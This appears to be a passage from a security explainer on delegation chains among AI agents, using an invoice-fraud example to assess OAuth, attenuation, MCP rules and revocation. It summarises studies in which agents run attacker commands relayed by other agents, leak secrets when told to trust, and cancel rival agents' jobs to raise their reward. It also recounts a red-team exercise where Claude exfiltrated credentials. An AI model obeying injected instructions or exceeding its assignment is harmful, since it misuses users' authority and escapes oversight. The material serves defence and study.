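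According to the article, each additional agent in a chain either reuses the original token, which gives it too much access, or has no token, which leaves its actions untracked. The fraudulent invoice is a third case, in which the finance agent has its own token, but that token isn't tied to what the employee allowed.

### Acting as the user or for the user

One way to restore the connection is to give the finance agent a token that names the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two forms. In impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so a service that accepts it can't tell the agent from the employee. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

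The payment service's log would show a payment by the employee in the first case, and a payment by the finance agent on her behalf in the second. Impersonation need not give the agent more power, since the issuer can limit the token to certain actions, a short period or a single use. But the service can't apply a rule such as "agents may not pay new suppliers" if it can't tell that an agent is involved. Websites have the same problem with an agent that works in the user's logged-in browser.

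The finance agent in the example does neither. The agent appears to the payment service to be acting on its own behalf, so the log contains no record of the employee.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

RFC 8693 describes how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an "actor token", which identifies the program that will act. It can also name the service it intends to call and request specific permissions there. The server checks the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. In the standard's example, a web service trades a token it received from a caller for one that it can use at a backend service for one minute.

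An agent should ask for as little as possible, because the standard treats a request as covering every listed permission at every listed service. If an agent lists two permissions, reading and writing, and two services, the mailbox and the payment service, it is asking for four rights. One of them is writing to the payment service, even if the agent only needed to write to the mailbox.

Many tokens consist of named fields called claims. RFC 8693 adds a claim named "act", for the current actor, which can contain another "act" claim for the actor before it. A token for the invoice job could therefore have this structure:

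- subject: the employee
- act: the finance agent
  - act: the assistant

This lets the payment service read that the job came through the assistant, which was one of the missing facts. But under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, and a service should base its decision on the current actor and the token's main claims.

The token also contains only the final set of permissions, so a service cannot verify from it whether the agents in between narrowed or widened the user's authorisation (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*). A program can also request and receive permissions that an agent earlier in the chain never had (Tallam, 2026, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*). An authorisation server can prohibit this, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to. The company could therefore have an accurate record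 of the whole chain and still pay the fraudster.

The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the authorisation server writes the "act" claim by itself, without a signature from the assistant to prove that it delegated the task.

### Attenuation and the intersection rule

Attenuation puts a limit on the chain. If cap₁ is the set of permissions that one agent holds and cap₂ the set that it hands to the next, the rule is

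cap₂ ⊆ cap₁

so every permission in the second set must also be in the first. Tallam applies this at every handover and then defines the authority of the whole chain as an intersection:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

K₀ is the set of permissions the user holds, and Kₙ is the set held by the agent that finally acts. A permission is valid only if the user and every agent in the chain held it and it has not expired at any step.

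For the invoice, assume these permissions:

- Employee: K₀ = {read mail, send mail, read invoices}
- Assistant: K₁ = {read mail}
- Finance agent: K₂ = {read invoices, create payments}

The first handover follows the attenuation rule because the employee can read mail herself, but the second breaks it because the assistant has neither of the finance agent's permissions. Enforcing that rule would stop the payment. Limiting the finance agent to the intersection of the three sets would also stop it, because the intersection is empty and the agent could do nothing on this job.

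The rules give the same result if every handover obeys attenuation, because each set of permissions then lies inside the one before it and the intersection is the last set. They differ when somebody skips the check at a handover, or when a sub-agent brings permissions of its own. A service that looks only at the finance agent's set would find permission to create payments, but one that computes the intersection would not.

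Neither rule distinguishes wanted payments from unwanted ones. Suppose the employee is allowed to make payments and has extended that permission to her assistant so that it can pay the regular bills on Fridays. The intersection is now {create payments}, so the fraudster's job is allowed.

Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy, because the deputy can never have more authority than the caller. This is true of callers in the delegation chain, but the chain starts with the employee, and the fraudster's words enter only as content. Attenuation therefore limits the fraudster to what the employee and her agents are all allowed to do. This reduces the possible damage, but the allowed actions may still include payments.

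How precisely the company describes a permission also matters. Tallam's version specifies a resource, an operation, conditions on the details and an expiry time. With such conditions, raising a payment limit from $500 to $5,000 at a handover would count as widening the permission. The O'Reilly article goes further and calls for each sub-agent to have strictly fewer permissions than its parent. An assistant with only one permission could then never delegate any use of it, even a mailbox search.

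### A legitimate payment that the intersection rule blocks

The same article's example of good practice conflicts with its own advice. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent sends a transfer request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs the authority to move money. The bookkeeping agent has to check that the payment request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent has to check that the transfer request came from an authorised bookkeeper.

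This is least privilege, but the intersection rule would block the payment. With some assumed permissions for the first two:

- Payer: {request payments}
- Bookkeeping agent: {request payments, read invoices}
- Banking agent: {transfer money}

The intersection of their permissions is empty, although everyone did their job and the payer wanted the bill paid. Hardy's compiler also needed access that its customers lacked, because it wrote usage statistics to a file they weren't allowed to touch. Many services exist to do things for people who can't do them directly, and a strict intersection rule would block all of these services.

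One solution is to pass down the chain the right to request a payment, but not the right to transfer money. The payer would hand on permission to request payment of one approved invoice to the supplier's registered account. That permission can pass through both agents without becoming broader. The banking agent would then check the request and make the transfer with its own authority. The fraudster's request would fail this check because an assistant that can only read mail has no right to request payments.

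The banking agent is still a privileged program acting for someone with less authority, so it can still become a confused deputy if it checks requests poorly. But the company now has only one check to get right, and the request being checked has a fixed form.

### What agent frameworks check

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, libraries that connect a model to tools and other agents. In *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether the default settings of three frameworks and the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would confine an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access.

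They also drew up eight requirements. Three concern the delegation chain: a record of who delegated what, a reduction in permissions at each handover, and revocation that reaches every enforcement point. Another three concern credentials, which should be short-lived, work only for their holder and rotate automatically. The last two are a tamper-evident log and enforcement outside the model.

| System | Method | Threats the defaults leave open | Requirements met by default |
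|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a scripted agent | All four | None of eight |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | All four | None of eight |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | All four | None of eight |
| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Three, and token theft in part | One fully, five partly |

Only the LangGraph result comes from running the framework. A script issued the forbidden calls in place of the model, so the test shows how the framework handles such calls but not how often a real model would make them. The CrewAI and AutoGen results depend on a reading of their code. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks.

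They work for VotalAI, a security company that could make money by closing the gap they report. Some of the paper's MCP ratings are also doubtful. One table rates MCP as partly covering key rotation and revocation but not audit logs, while another reverses those ratings. The paper says MCP fully meets only one requirement, short-lived tokens, but the MCP specification recommends them without requiring them.

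*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), by an independent researcher, had already reached a similar conclusion about some of the same software. The paper examines the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. It distinguishes controlling which tools an agent has from checking each use of a tool. If an agent has a refund tool, for example, a framework may check that the amount is a number and the account number is text. A check on the individual call would also determine whether this refund may go to this account.

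LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose an agent's tools, but none checked the values in each call by default. LlamaIndex confirmed that the tool existed and then ran it with whatever values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit could limit the types of action and what the key could access, but within those limits it forwarded whatever customer and amount the model chose. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a fixed instruction to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

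This supports the LangGraph row of the table, the only overlap between the two studies. Mellafe Zuvic looked at one agent calling its tools and did not test delegation. The audit also excluded Stripe's remote servers, which may have further checks. The work is independent of VotalAI, but Mellafe Zuvic proposes his own control for the gap.

He also reports a test of 27 models, which matters here because a company may well run its sub-agents on cheaper models. The 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for the 15 flagship models. The scenarios came from one author, the averages have no confidence intervals, and some flagship models also did badly.

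### What MCP's authorisation rules cover

MCP matters more than any single framework because so many products use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million. Dantuluri and Sundi rated the version released on 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and its rules apply only to connections over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the agent should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in, so the rules don't cover many local tools.

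Where the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation rules apply, they tie each token to a particular service. The agent's software must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. If the server needs to call a further service, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to get a separate token from that service's own authorisation server. It must not forward the token it received.

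If the finance agent were an MCP server, it would therefore have to reject the assistant's mail token. It would also need its own token for the payment service, which in the example it already has. The rules prevent one token from being passed down the whole chain, but they don't require the second token to be narrower than the first, so a company could follow them exactly and still lose the $8,400.

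The specification addresses one kind of confused deputy. An MCP server may connect many applications to an outside service under a single identity, and an attacker could exploit a user's earlier approval to get a token for the attacker's own application. The specification therefore requires the server to get the user's consent for each newly registered application. This protects the login, but the invoice fraud happens after every login has succeeded.

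Permissions can also grow over time. If a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the software should ask for a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing ones:

S_new = S_old ∪ S_needed

An assistant that starts by reading files and later needs to write one will request both read and write permission. This doesn't break attenuation, because the authorisation server can ask the user before granting more. Requesting both also saves her from repeated interruptions. But the set of permissions never shrinks under this procedure, so one she approved for a task in March may still be there in June.

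In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts six changes to authorisation in the July version of MCP and considers none of them fundamentally new. The changes clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP, including how an agent on a long task can request a refresh token. Established practice does not generally require an agent to narrow permissions when it passes them to another agent, so these changes do not add that requirement.

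### Work on standards for delegation

Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, try to fill the gap. In a draft by Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, a token would carry a signed record of each handover. No handover could widen the permissions, and the delegating agent could add its own signature. The authorisation server could also stop and ask the user, for example before an agent first delegates to another.

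The payment service could then check that nobody had widened the employee's grant. But this version of the draft covers only straight chains, not cases where several paths lead to the same agent. The finance agent takes jobs from several programs, so it would have to keep each job's permissions separate. If it pooled them, a job from the assistant could use permissions that came with a job from the accounts department.

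The draft dates from June 2026 and expires on 8 December unless renewed. Like the other proposals here, it is an individual submission and has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. A companion document, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., July 2026), describes how to combine several OAuth extensions for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the "act" claim; existing specifications do not provide one.

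*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the consent request name the specific agent that would act for the user. The draft expired in February 2026.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards used across the web, has mostly worked on describing the problem. In October 2025 it published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. One of the difficulties the paper raises, according to The Paypers, is recursive delegation, where agents create or instruct other agents. In March 2026 a group at the foundation sent NIST a response on agent security. Biometric Update reports that the community group behind this work will not draft formal standards.

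In *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation considers existing frameworks adequate for some uses, including agents that work within a single organisation. The invoice fraud happens in such a setting, since every program in the chain belongs to one company. But the company can fix this by configuring its authorisation server to refuse wider permissions and its payment service to demand proof of delegation. The frameworks allow these measures but don't require them.

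A company loses that freedom if the finance agent belongs to an outside accounting firm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those under one organisation, those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can change every agent only in the first kind. In the other two, the company would depend on the accounting firm to honour the company's limits, and a common standard would help most there.

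### Cancelling a chain

Suppose the employee notices the fraud at 7:10 and disconnects her assistant. The mail service cancels the assistant's token, but the finance agent's credential doesn't depend on that token and keeps working. Somebody has to realise that a second agent is involved and stop it separately.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee a better result. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The standard lets each implementation decide whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one. If the finance agent had exchanged the assistant's token at 7:05 for one that lasts an hour, it could have continued until 8:05.

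Longer chains of agents can extend access further. If every new token lasts L hours and each agent hands over to the next just before its own token expires, a chain of n tokens can last almost n × L hours. Three one-hour tokens, for example, would last nearly three hours in total.

Tallam's model includes a rule that a delegated permission may not have a longer lifetime than its parent. Comparing lifetimes alone would not help here, because all three tokens last exactly an hour. The server has to compare the times at which they end:

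t_child + τ_child ≤ t_parent + τ_parent

where t is the time of issue and τ the lifetime. The whole chain then ends no later than the first token. The intersection rule has the same effect if the service checks every link at each use, because a permission that has expired anywhere drops out of the result.

Waiting for permissions to expire is still slower than cancelling them. Tallam's intersection uses the permissions each party had at the handover. If the company revokes the employee's right to make payments an hour later, a chain she has already started keeps that right until it expires. Stopping the chain immediately requires a separate signal to every place that accepts its permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can cancel a token and everything derived from it, because every tool call in their design passes through the broker.

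### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

A sub-agent can also keep running after the agent that started it has finished or crashed. Suppose the assistant asks the finance agent to retry a failed payment every hour until it succeeds, and then crashes. The finance agent keeps its task and credential, but nobody reads its reports or answers its questions. If the employee cancels the order that afternoon, the assistant can't relay the cancellation to the finance agent.

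RFC 8693 lets an authorisation server issue a refresh token during a token exchange. An overnight job may need one once the original credential has stopped working, but an abandoned sub-agent can also use one to keep running, so the standard makes such orphaned agents possible. AgentForger relied on a similar kind of persistence.

Tallam would forbid open-ended delegation and have a controlling program renew each permission at intervals. If the assistant had to renew the finance agent's permission every five minutes and then crashed, the finance agent would keep its permission for at most five more minutes. But each sub-agent would need 288 renewals a day, and a network failure of a few minutes could stop a legitimate job halfway through.

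Renewal controls only the authority the supervisor delegated. The finance agent's company credential did not come from the assistant, so it would still work after the missed renewal. The payment service would have to require both the credential and a current delegation for each job.

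## Why agents obey other agents

The payment service allowed the $8,400 payment to the fraudster because it lacked the information to reject it. The finance agent could have stopped the payment earlier, when its model received the request to pay an unfamiliar account. Whether a model flags such a request may depend on who appears to have sent it, and this one came from one of the company's own agents.

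According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents typically carry out a main agent's instructions without checking them independently. This is practical, because a sub-agent that questioned every job would save little work. But the main agent may itself be following an outsider's instructions.

### The same command by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that were current in July 2025. They gave agents command-line access to a virtual machine and tried to make them install malware that would give an attacker control of the machine.

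The command reached the agent in one of three ways. In the first test, the user typed it. In the second, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in it. In the third, an agent without a command line read the hidden text and passed the command to an agent that had one. The researchers wrote six versions of the attack, tried each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked.

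| | User typed it | Retrieved document | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable models (of 18) | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Versions that worked, all models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |
| Claude 4 Opus (of 6 versions) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 6) | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 (of 6) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Magistral Medium (of 6) | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Every model ran the malware at least once when another agent passed on the command, though this required only one success in up to 18 attempts per model. Across all models, about 19% of the versions failed even when they came through another agent, a figure calculated from the paper's results for each version. The route mattered most for models that were otherwise hard to fool. Llama 4 refused every version from a user or a document but ran four of the six from another agent. Magistral Medium, however, was easier to attack through a document than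 through another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the receiving agent got a different message from the ones used in the other two tests. Those messages surrounded the command with pushy and openly suspicious wording. The calling agent dropped that wording and passed on only the command. The receiving agent's standing instructions also told it to expect requests from other agents. Either change could have made a refusal less likely. Separating these explanations would require a user to type the bare command to the same agent, which the researchers did not test.

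The effect is a problem for a company whatever its cause. When the invoice assistant turns a fraudster's email into a short payment request with a payee and an amount, it removes the signs of fraud that might have alerted the finance agent.

The attacks' success also depended on the tools available. In the direct test, five models ran the command even though they had recognised it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues describe this as treating the presence of a tool as permission to use it. They then gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models put the attacker's command into the tool's input. The attack through another agent failed on all three, because the receiving agent used only the address it needed. That attack worked again with a more flexible tool that could start other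 programs.

### Newer models and a malicious colleague

These models are now more than a year old. More recent evidence comes from *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), a study of "hop-by-hop" delegation, in which no main agent plans the work. Each agent does the part of a task it can, then chooses another agent and sends it the rest. When an agent decides the task is done, it answers the user. Nobody sees the whole process, so a malicious agent can influence everything that happens after its turn.

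In the experiment, teams of four agents worked on puzzles in which each agent held part of the necessary information. For each attack, the researchers ran 20 puzzles five times and made one randomly chosen agent malicious. They tested GPT-6.1-Sol and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B.

In one attack, the malicious agent told an honest agent to give the user a wrong answer. On puzzles that the team normally solved, this worked in 86% of runs with GPT-6.1-Sol and 91% with Qwen, counting only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the task reached it 73% of the time, so the attack spoiled about 63% (0.73 × 0.86) of all runs on those puzzles. In some of the runs that weren't spoiled, the honest agent noticed the falsehood and answered correctly. The Qwen figure is based on only about 22 runs, because the Qwen team answered correctly in just 38 of 100 runs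 without an attacker.

The malicious agent could also ask for another agent's stored records of earlier tasks. Laws and colleagues measured how closely the text it obtained matched the records most relevant to the current puzzle. The average match was 94% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 55% for Qwen, which refused more often.

However, GPT-6.1-Sol did not obey every request. When the malicious agent asked the other agent for its system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, the match was only 1%, against 33% for Qwen. Laws and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-6.1-Sol was trained to refuse such requests. If so, training can make a model resist another agent's requests, at least the kinds its developers anticipated.

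Other attacks wasted resources without necessarily changing the answer. In one, the malicious agent padded the task with extra text, so GPT-6.1-Sol had to read 7.7 times as many tokens as normal. In another, it appointed itself coordinator, which made Qwen's runs take 3.2 times as long.

These results show that a recent model will often do what a malicious agent asks, but without the same requests from a user for comparison, they can't show that it trusts agents more than people. The puzzles also had no real consequences, and a model might be more careful with a bank transfer.

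### Telling an agent whom to trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the trust between agents. In each of its 19 scenarios, one agent held confidential information and another asked it for help. For example, a project manager's agent might need a team's total pay to prepare a budget. The agent with the payroll data should provide the total without listing anyone's salary.

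The researchers set trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In the published scenarios, this setting is a statement that the agent does not trust the other party at all or trusts them very much. Across 1,488 conversations, they measured how often an agent disclosed more than the task required. The table gives average rates in AgentScope, the main framework they used.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
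|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

To summarise how strongly a model reacted to trust, they calculated the variance of its three leakage rates:

AD = [(L₀.₁ − L̄)² + (L₀.₅ − L̄)² + (L₀.₉ − L̄)²] / 3

where L is the leakage rate at each level and L̄ is their mean. For Llama the mean is 0.327 and AD is 0.078, about three times GPT's 0.024. A low AD does not make a system safe. DeepSeek reacted much less to trust in the AutoGen framework, but only because it already leaked in 38% of conversations at the lowest level.

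Leakage rose with trust on average, but in one AutoGen scenario it fell from 80% to 40%. Some of the increase may come from the study's design, since Xu and colleagues describe the trust setting as adjusting how strictly an agent refuses and how much detail it gives. Some disclosures were also arguably reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold catches fire and a trusted employee asks for the password to help move the gold. The agent has instructions to keep the password secret, but many human managers would share it.

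Xu and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that higher trust made agents more successful at their tasks, which would mean that companies must trade safety for performance. The success rates they quote for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its leakage rates, and the graph they cite plots leakage. Both metrics they define also concern leakage.

Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to leakage 41% of the time, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. An agent may be less guarded against a plausible emergency than against an obvious attack, and the fraudster's overdue bill in the invoice case resembles an emergency.

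Of the two remedies tested, one splits a secret among several agents so that no single agent can reveal it, and the other adds a "guardian" agent that reviews disclosures. At the highest trust level, splitting cut Llama's leakage from 71% to 38%, and the guardian cut it to 36%. At the lowest level, leakage rose from 5% to 15% with splitting and to 9% with the guardian.

### Exceeding an assignment without an attacker

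An agent can also interfere with another's work when no outsider has sent it a command. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies agents whose permissions are wider than their assignments. It defines a violation as an action that the system permits but that falls outside the agent's assignment and changes something belonging to another agent. Permissions often exceed assignments because companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments may change every hour.

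In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each agent's written instructions were to manage its own release, but its role also allowed it to cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied three things: whether the agents competed, whether the prompt listed cancelling the other agent's jobs as an option, and whether it stated what cancelling them would achieve.

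The competitive reward was

R = 50 + (S_own − S_other) / 2

where each S is a score from 0 to 100. If an agent was failing with a score of 0 and the other was on course for 100, its reward was 0. By cancelling the other's work and reducing that score to 0, it could raise its own reward to 50 without making any progress on its release. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times per model.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
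|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, with or without competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed with its effect, no competition | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed with its effect, competition | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Agents in this experiment had the tool for interfering with each other in every condition, but they used it that way only when the prompt listed that specific action. A developer might create such a list for convenience, for instance by having the software display every job an agent's role can control. Competition alone had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5, but stating the effect of the action made all three models interfere more often. In 88% of the violations in this environment, the agent's written reasoning mentioned its reward or its standing relative to the other agent.

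An agent may still take an action that isn't on the list. In an earlier, smaller test with a simulated security team, GLM-5 interfered in 1 of 10 runs even though that action wasn't listed.

Newer models interfered less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs, although at least 20 of those runs did not list the action. When the action and its effect were listed, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 runs of the security test. The newer models usually cited harm or fairness when they refused, and mentioned the limits of their assignment less often, so they might still exceed an assignment if doing so seemed harmless. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra never interfered, but it returned no text on most calls, so its result is weak evidence of restraint.

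Kanchi then added a check outside the model that blocked any action on a resource the agent had not been assigned. In a revised security test with 40 runs per model, the check reduced the number of runs in which the other agent missed a deadline from 15 to zero with Sonnet 4.5 and from 14 to zero with DeepSeek. But an agent could still jump the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which the check could not detect because the agent was changing only its own record.

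All of this happened in simulations designed to reward interference. In the software test, the agent that started behind never completed its own release, so Kanchi cannot show that it passed up an honest approach that would have worked. However, real agents have exceeded their assignments even when they were not competing. Kanchi cites Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Those models mistakenly treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise, whereas Kanchi's agents received written instructions about which resources were theirs.

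### What a signed message would prove

If agents are too ready to believe each other, one response is to make them prove who they are. Laws and colleagues designed a protocol in which every agent signs its messages with a private key. Each message also includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the message before it:

m_i = (task details, sender, receiver, work done, work remaining, H(m_{i−1}))

where H is the hash function. Changing an earlier message would change its fingerprint and break the link to the next one. An agent receiving a task can therefore verify who handled it, in what order, and whether anyone altered the user's original request. The user can also specify which agents may take part. The checks take very little time compared with the calls to the models.

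This would stop an outsider from posing as the invoice assistant and expose an agent that secretly rewrote the user's request. Of the 13 attacks that Laws and colleagues tested, four broke the protocol's rules, and the agents detected these while the task was running. They could only narrow the blame to the sender and the receiver, because the receiver might have falsified the evidence against the sender.

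The other nine attacks followed the rules. An agent misled by a hostile email can still produce a valid signature, just as it can still use a token bound to it. The attacker also doesn't need access to the channel between agents. In one experiment cited in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a single manipulated image spread to more than a million agents because each affected agent passed it on through its normal messages.

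In the invoice case, a signature would correctly show the finance agent that the job came from the assistant. If the agent's model took the signature as a reason to trust the content, the agent might be even less likely to question the payment. Xu and colleagues did not test signatures, but their results give some reason to worry about this.

The signed record would still be useful if it began with the employee's own request, because a reader could then see that she had asked for a summary and the assistant had requested a payment. Laws and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to audit such records from teams running on the same model. For the nine attacks that followed the rules, the auditor identified the malicious agent in 83% to 100% of cases.

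But the researchers told the auditor that an attack had taken place and asked it only to name the culprit. They did not measure how often it accused an honest agent after an ordinary task, so the results don't show whether a company could run it on every job. The auditor also works from the finished record, so it might trace the fraudulent job back to the assistant, but only after the finance agent had made the payment.

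## Design flaws and implementation bugs compared

A programmer who checked the company's code after the $8,400 payment might find no mistake, because every program had done what its design allowed. In software security, this kind of problem is called a design flaw. OpenClaw's gateway had an implementation bug, which a programmer could find at the place in the code where the gateway skipped the origin check.

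### The older distinction

An implementation bug arises when code departs from the intended design, whereas a design flaw remains even when the code follows the design correctly. Suppose a bank wants to limit each customer to $500 a day from its cash machines. If the code forgets to count withdrawals from a second machine, that is a bug, and correcting the code restores the limit. If the design stores the day's total on the customer's card, where someone with the right equipment can reset it, that is a flaw, and the bank has to store the total somewhere else even if the code does exactly what the designers asked.

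Gary McGraw, who has written several books on building secure software, argued in 2014 that his field paid too much attention to bugs. ADTmag's *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014) quotes him as saying that "half of the problem is a design problem". That August, a group at the IEEE, an engineering association, published a list of ten common design flaws that McGraw helped write. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Center for Secure Design* (2014) says the list drew on data from leading technology companies.

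*Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) gives an off-by-one error in a list of values as a typical bug. A flaw lies deeper and comes from "a mistake or oversight at the design level".

Some of their advice fits AI agents closely. They tell designers to authorise after authenticating, the step Weizman found missing in ThisBash.

They also tell designers to keep data strictly apart from instructions. A program can do this with a database by sending a customer's name separately from the command that looks it up. A language model receives the employee's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of text, and its developers have no equally firm way to separate them.

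The distinction is hard to apply when nobody has published the design. A missing check may be the programmer's oversight, or the designer may never have asked for it. Luz calls three of the gateway's problems "common implementation mistakes": the incomplete origin check, the trust in local connections and the weak limits on password guesses. But trusting local connections looks more like a design decision, since the gateway treated them differently at several points.

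### Three questions

The following questions are a rough, unofficial test based on the definitions. They don't come from McGraw or the IEEE group.

- Would a correct implementation of the documented design still allow the attack?
- Does a patch close one path, or every path of the same kind?
- Can the code's owner fix the problem alone, or must someone reduce the authority granted to the agent?

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a clear example of an implementation bug. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code processed a downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether she trusted the folder. In the most direct case, the settings contained a command that ran automatically. A correct implementation would have waited for her answer, and Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code do so, without removing any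 of the agent's permissions. Three reports followed the same pattern, so implementation bugs can also recur in related forms.

The other case is from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine set-up steps included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. No check failed, because Claude Code is supposed to do what its user types. Anthropic acknowledges that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses Claude Code can reach would prevent such an attack.

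The six main cases are less clear.

| Case | Would a correct implementation still allow it? | What does a patch close? | Who can fix it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw gateway | No for the skipped origin check; yes for the trust in local connections | The route from websites | The developers fixed the entry within a day; the owner decides what the agent can reach | Mixed: a bug let the attacker in, and the design gave the attacker wide access |
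| ClaudeBleed | Yes, because Anthropic chose to accept messages from claude.ai | One path; LayerX soon reported another | Anthropic, by requiring better evidence than the page's address | Mostly a flaw: a trusted page can run an outsider's script |
| ThisBash | Yes, if a logged-in session is enough to give orders | Dispatch only; Weizman says two other features allow the same attack | Anthropic, by requiring evidence of each command | Flaw: the system treated a login as approval of later commands |
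| AgentForger | No for the link that submitted an instruction; yes for the builder's power to turn off approvals | The forged request, and possibly nothing more | OpenAI, which released a fix in four days | Mixed: a familiar web bug reached a builder that could weaken its own controls |
| PleaseFix | Yes, because Comet's agent reads invitations and acts with the user's access | One path at a time; Zenity bypassed the first file block within four days | Perplexity for files; 1Password and its users also had to act on passwords | Mostly a flaw: text from outsiders could direct the user's authority |
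| Salesloft Drift | Yes, because a bearer token works for any holder | Revocation stops the stolen tokens, but not the next theft | Salesloft, the connected services and some customers all had to act | Flaw in the credentials, after an operational failure exposed them |

Several verdicts are mixed because a bug can let an attacker in while the design determines how much the attacker can then do. If the OpenClaw gateway had only displayed the weather, the missing origin check would still have been a bug, but it would have drawn little attention. The table can't show how common design flaws are among agent vulnerabilities generally, because these cases attracted attention largely for the access they gave.

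The Drift breach also involved a failure that was neither a design flaw nor an implementation bug. An attacker reached the tokens after finding secrets in Salesloft's GitHub account. Storing secrets carelessly is an operational mistake, which can happen even when the code is correct.

Fixing a design flaw doesn't always require taking authority away from the agent. Claude Cowork had a network filter that allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it was designed to check only the destination.

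Anthropic fixed this design flaw by also checking that each request carried the session's own token. This changed the assumption behind the filter rather than just blocking one malicious file. Anthropic made the fix alone, and it did not make the product less useful because Cowork could still use the service.

### The case for calling them ordinary bugs

The attacks in the table arguably involve little that is new. AgentForger began with request forgery, ShadowPrompt and the Atlas attack both began with script injection, and the OpenClaw takeover began with a poor origin check. Web developers have dealt with all of these flaws for years. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the types of error behind software vulnerabilities, has entries for each of them and for the confused deputy (CWE-441).

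Ordinary engineering also often fixed these bugs quickly. The fixes for OpenClaw, Atlas and AgentForger each took four days or less. The developers found where their software accepted something it should have rejected and changed it, without needing a new theory of delegation.

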